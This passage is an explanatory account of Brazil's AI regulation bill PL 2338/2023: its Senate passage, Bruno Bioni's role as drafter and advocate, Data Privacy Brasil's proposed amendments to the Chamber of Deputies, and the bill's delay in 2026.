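All three objections reflect a broader one, that regulation slows innovation. Bioni and colleagues had answered it in 2023, arguing that the choice was between kinds of innovation, not between innovation and rights, and that a risk-based law spares most systems the heaviest duties. The argument is sound, but the study did not estimate what those duties would cost a small company with a high-risk product.

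### What the Senate passed

Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, shows that Gomes filed two more versions after the one that Data Privacy Brasil had endorsed, the first on 3 December, the date of the organisation's note, and the second on 5 December. Between 28 November and 3 December, the number of amendments that he accepted in part rose from 29 to 58. The organisation's support for the November text therefore cannot be read as approval of everything in the final one. The record lists amendments by number and senator, not by content, so it does not show which of industry's three demands succeeded.

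The committee approved the bill on 5 December and the full Senate on 10 December. Four senators are on record as voting against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate rejected the remaining amendments and shelved PL 21/2020, the bill that had started the debate. In March 2025 it sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber of Deputies, where impact assessments and training data came up again.

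### Bioni as drafter and advocate

Bioni helped write the draft, and his organisation then studied it, testified about it and campaigned for it. In July 2023 he and Mendes, the Commission's rapporteur, argued in a newspaper article with the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida that Brazil could lead the way in regulating AI. In its report on 2022 and 2023, Data Privacy Brasil listed Bioni's appointment to the Commission among the impacts of its AI project. It evidently saw his seat as part of its advocacy, though the Senate had appointed him as an individual expert.

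Bioni openly defended a bill he had helped draft. This had advantages, because senators knew his role and he could explain why the draft looked as it did. His organisation had also criticised PL 21/2020 before the Commission existed, so it had not formed its views to defend his work.

One of the 2023 study's three authors had helped to draft the bill, which the study ranked above its Brazilian rivals. His biographical note in the study lists his degrees, his book and his professional memberships but not his seat on the Commission, so a reader new to the subject could have taken the study for an outsider's assessment. The study did find real faults in the bill, which counts in its favour, but nearly all of them were places where the bill should have done more. It gave much less attention to whether the bill already required too much of anyone, and testing that would take a source with no part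 in the drafting.

His influence on the wording is also easy to overstate. He was one of 18 members, the published accounts do not credit him with any particular article, and Gomes rewrote the text several times before the vote.

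## Proposals to the Chamber of Deputies and work abroad, 2024–2026

The Chamber of Deputies sent PL 2338/2023 to a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) scheduled hearings until September 2025, after which Ribeiro would write a report for the committee to debate and vote on. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September and published a summary of what outside speakers said.

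In September Data Privacy Brasil also sent the committee its own amendments, in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), which is addressed to the deputies' advisers. For each change, the document gives a reason, the Senate's wording and the proposed wording. The parts on data sharing came from joint work with IDP, where Bioni teaches.

### Defence and vulnerable groups

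The Senate text exempts AI systems developed and used solely for national defence. Data Privacy Brasil accepted that defence needs its own legal rules, but proposed an amendment to make the exemption subject to due process and to the AI law's principles and foundations. It borrowed the idea from the LGPD, which puts similar conditions on its own defence exemption. Someone harmed by a military system could at least cite these principles in court. But the amendment names no authority to check compliance, and the rest of the law, including its impact assessments, would still not apply.

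The bill often refers to "vulnerable groups" but defines only "vulnerability". Data Privacy Brasil proposed defining these groups, partly inspired by the European Union's AI Act, as people more likely to suffer disproportionate harm from an AI system's failures or biases because of characteristics such as age, disability, race or income. The definition matters because the bill requires systems intended for vulnerable groups to use plain language and serve those groups' best interests. But it is very broad. In Brazil, income alone could bring in a large part of the population, and it is unclear whether an app for the general public would then count as intended for a vulnerable group.

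### The right to object to AI training

Data Privacy Brasil named X, LinkedIn and Meta as companies that had decided to change their privacy policies and train AI models by default on users' posts, which could go back years.

Under the LGPD, the network needs a legal basis for the new use. It could ask for consent, but companies have relied on "legitimate interest", which lets them use data without consent as long as their purpose is legitimate and does not override people's rights. The user can look for an opt-out form or invoke article 18 of the LGPD, which lets people object when their data is used without consent and in breach of the law. If the network refuses, she can complain to the ANPD or go to court.

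A user can rely on article 18 only if there has been a breach. The network can reply that its legitimate interest makes the training lawful, and the user must then dispute this while knowing little about how it uses her posts. The ANPD's guide to legitimate interest treats the right to object as essential. Data Privacy Brasil argued that the ANPD's work and the existing remedies had still not been enough to deal with several companies training on users' posts at once.

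Its amendment would add to article 5 of the bill a right to object to the use of personal data for building datasets and training AI systems. The rights in article 5 apply at every level of risk. Users could also object without first proving that the network had broken the law.

It would still be an opt-out, so the network could train on her posts until she objected, and people who never noticed the new policy would stay in the dataset. The amendment sets no deadline for the network's reply and doesn't cover what happens to a model already trained on her posts. Removing one person's data from a finished model is hard, so a late objection might protect only what she posted afterwards.

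In 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved two other related bills. The first gives consumers the right to human review of automated decisions and to the deletion of data, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The second, PL 6706/25, applies data protection rules to data used by AI systems, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reported in August. The second bill would make it harder for a company to claim that training falls outside privacy law. It would help the user in this example less, because her problem is with the data protection rules themselves.

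Data Privacy Brasil also proposed a right not to be abusively manipulated by AI in ways that harm a person's autonomy. It was worried about chatbots that flatter users or seem human, and about heavy use that can worsen paranoia or a distorted sense of reality in some people. It expected the right to push developers towards designs that seem less human. The amendment does not define "abusive", so regulators and courts would have to decide when a chatbot's friendliness becomes abusive manipulation.

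### How an impact assessment would run

Under the Senate text, a company may carry out a preliminary assessment of its system's risk. Data Privacy Brasil wanted to make this compulsory, arguing that companies would benefit from knowing early whether they needed a full algorithmic impact assessment. But the change would add a task for makers of low-risk systems, even if the ANPD simplified the preliminary assessment.

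The Senate text lets both the ANPD and the sectoral regulators set criteria for full assessments and decide how often companies must update them. It also lets sectoral regulators relax the requirements. Data Privacy Brasil wanted the ANPD to issue general rules first, after which sectoral regulators could add details for their sectors. Otherwise, it argued, enforcement in each sector would have to wait for its regulator, and companies with a slow regulator would escape the duty for longer than others. A regulator that moved quickly might also have to rewrite its rules once the ANPD published its own.

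Under these proposals, the assessment of a tool that ranks patients waiting for surgery would run roughly like this:

1. Before selling the tool, the developer carries out a preliminary assessment. It finds that the tool is high-risk, which triggers a full assessment.
2. The developer decides what the assessment will cover and who is responsible for it. It invites the people affected to take part, including vulnerable groups, and civil society organisations can represent them.
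3. It records how the tool works, its benefits, its known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and how many people it could harm. It also tests for discrimination, for example by checking whether the tool ranks poor patients lower because they have seen fewer doctors.
4. It reduces the risks it has found and justifies any that remain.
5. It shares the assessment with the health regulator and publishes it in an accessible form, leaving out trade secrets.
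6. Once hospitals are using the tool, it keeps monitoring the risks, updates the assessment after significant changes and immediately reports any serious unexpected risk.

Public participation would be required unless the ANPD, working with the sectoral regulator, simplified or waived it. Under the Senate text, regulators decide when participation is needed.

The Senate text also makes only an assessment's conclusions public. With the full document, a patients' association could check whether the developer had tested the tool on people like its members. But the exception for trade secrets would remain, and a company could use it to withhold the most revealing test results. Data Privacy Brasil set no deadline for publication. One of its new articles describes a simplified procedure without specifying which systems qualify, so companies might argue that it applies to all systems.

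Bioni has argued more generally for this kind of openness. When MIT Sloan Management Review asked him, he disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. He compared AI with food safety and environmental protection, where the level of public scrutiny drives risk management, and said that a huge gap in information was holding AI back. His main concern was whether society was expanding its ability to manage risk democratically, because otherwise AI might lead to "technocracy". He described President Biden's executive order on AI as a current effort, so he probably answered before President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

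### The ANPD and the sectoral regulators

The Senate text makes the ANPD the coordinator of the SIA, but leaves much of the power with sectoral regulators such as Anvisa (health) and Anatel (telecommunications). Data Privacy Brasil wanted to change this division of power.

| Question | Senate text | Data Privacy Brasil's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which uses are high-risk? | Sectoral regulators draw up lists and the ANPD publishes them together | The ANPD can also revise the lists |
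| Who writes the rules? | The ANPD writes general rules and sectoral regulators write specific ones | Sectoral regulators can write specific rules only after the ANPD has set guidelines |
| Who investigates high-risk systems? | The ANPD can investigate together with sectoral regulators | The ANPD has priority in opening cases and can invite sectoral regulators to join |
| What is the role of Cade, the competition authority? | It receives information from the SIA and can order access to training data | It becomes a member of the SIA and can take part in joint investigations |

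In the surgery example, Anvisa might leave ranking tools off its high-risk list. The Senate text would let the ANPD reclassify a particular tool together with sectoral regulators. Under the proposal, the ANPD could change the list itself, after giving the affected companies a chance to defend themselves.

Data Privacy Brasil's reason was legal certainty, since two regulators with overlapping powers can give a company contradictory orders. But Anvisa knows more about medicine than the ANPD does, and Data Privacy Brasil acknowledged the technical expertise of sectoral regulators. The plan also depends heavily on the ANPD working quickly, because sectoral regulators could not issue their own AI rules until the ANPD had written its general rules. The proposal calls the general rules a priority but sets no deadline for them. It would also give more power to a regulator that Data Privacy Brasil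 has trained and that Bioni advises through the CNPD.

On Cade, the organisation agreed with the authority's January 2024 submission. It added that the bill did not explain how Cade would get access to training data or coordinate its inquiries with the SIA. It also asked regulators to consider the effects on competition when they let companies test AI under relaxed rules. Pricing algorithms, for instance, can help small businesses compete but also create competition risks that authorities do not yet understand well.

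The bill also creates an expert committee, the Cecia, in a single short article. Data Privacy Brasil wanted its members to come from government, science, business and civil society, with a balance of regions, genders and races. It also wanted the ANPD to be required to give the committee a permanent secretariat and a budget. The CNPD was one of the models. Bioni's experience of a council that had stopped meeting may help explain why the organisation asked for guaranteed support.

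### Data sharing, police and data centres

Data Privacy Brasil wanted the bill to define data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that control how organisations collect, use and share data. It also wanted a definition of "data ecosystems", shared systems through which governments, companies and civil society can exchange data. Public bodies would publish data of public interest under open licences and share data with one another more efficiently. Sectoral regulators could set up data ecosystems in areas such as health and education.

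The organisation argued that AI depends on good and ethically sourced data, so the AI law should set basic principles and leave the details to later laws. Brazil's 2014 internet law had done something similar for privacy before the LGPD.

These proposals are in tension with the organisation's earlier case against a federal register that pools citizens' data. It tried to resolve this by proposing that data sharing must serve the public interest and protect personal data. It went further for the police, proposing to ban any link between their AI systems and sensitive public databases, such as health or welfare records, unless a specific law allowed it. It also called for a public register of police AI systems and an independent opinion on discrimination before the police used one, but it did not ask for a general ban on police facial recognition.

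Its wording on the courts is less careful. It would add "administrative procedures" to the high-risk uses of AI in the justice system but keep the Senate's exclusion for systems that support administrative acts. A court using AI to sort case files could therefore read the article as either classifying that use as high-risk or excluding it.

Data Privacy Brasil also wanted the public to have a right to environmental, urban and social information about data centres, because cities and states were using tax breaks to compete for them. Companies that received public money or tax exemptions would have to publish this information and answer requests for it, and could not treat their energy and water use as a trade secret. A town could then compare the cost of a tax break with the water a data centre would use.

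### What business wanted

FIEMG, the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, also studied the Senate text's possible effects on companies and called for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights (FIEMG, 2025). Both FIEMG and Data Privacy Brasil regarded legal uncertainty as a problem. Data Privacy Brasil proposed a more detailed law and a stronger central regulator, which would make companies' duties clearer but also heavier.

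An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) was more sceptical, warning that the bill, unless changed, could undermine the predictability it promised. Some of Data Privacy Brasil's amendments respond to this concern. For example, a standard method for assessments would protect a company that acted in good faith from being penalised for choosing the wrong method. Others, such as compulsory preliminary assessments, would probably worry businesses more.

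### Delay in the Chamber

By May 2026 the government had proposed a separate bill to create the SIA, to go through the Chamber alongside PL 2338/2023. The Senate's version of PL 2338/2023 only authorises the executive to set up the system. The government probably wanted to avoid a legal challenge, since the Constitution allows only the president to introduce many kinds of bills on the organisation of the executive. The ANPD's powers therefore depend on both bills.

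PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reports that Ribeiro argued for a "living law" at a forum in Portugal. According to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026), he also asked Congress to prioritise incentives for data centres but ruled out adding them to the AI bill. Keeping the incentives separate could weaken the case for Data Privacy Brasil's article on data centres, because deputies could argue that it belonged in the incentives bill.

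In early June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, hoped for a committee vote by the 9th and a vote of the full Chamber by the end of the month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On the 9th he postponed the vote. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that he wanted to talk to the Senate first. Ribeiro was also still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*.

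Motta had some reason for caution, because if the Chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can restore its own wording. Bitencourt (2026) gave a more political explanation in *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições*, writing that Motta saw little point in hurrying while relations between President Lula and the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, were strained.

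By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies still had to follow the Superior Electoral Court's strict rules for the campaign. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No later vote is confirmed. Ribeiro does not appear to have published his text, so it is not yet clear which of Data Privacy Brasil's proposals he has accepted.

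### The T20 and international standards

Brazil held the G20 presidency in 2024. The T20 and other groups that advise the G20 jointly issued the São Luís Declaration on AI. The declaration covers discrimination, sustainability, open data, transparency and accountability, and supports "data justice", the idea that the benefits and harms of using data should fall fairly on different groups. The T20 also proposed a Data20, or D20, to bring different parts of society into the G20's work on data.

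G20 governments did not have to adopt the declaration's recommendations, and its clearest use so far has been in Brazil. In 2025, Data Privacy Brasil cited the declaration to support its own definition of data governance and its plan for a more representative expert committee. It also linked the declaration's call for open data to the federal government's plan for a "sovereign cloud", computing infrastructure under national control. Bioni had helped to lead the T20's work, so the declaration is not fully independent support for his organisation's proposals.

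The organisation also drew on the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. The compact calls for responsible data governance and a UN scientific panel on AI, which was another model for the Cecia. Brazil had endorsed the compact, so Data Privacy Brasil could present its amendments as a way to carry out the country's existing commitments, but the compact does not require any particular wording in Brazilian law.

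The 2025 submission drew on a wider range of countries than the organisation's 2023 study. It cited the African Union's data policy framework on data justice and a BRICS leaders' declaration on digital sovereignty. Much of the detail still came from European law, including models for data sharing and for the right not to be manipulated.
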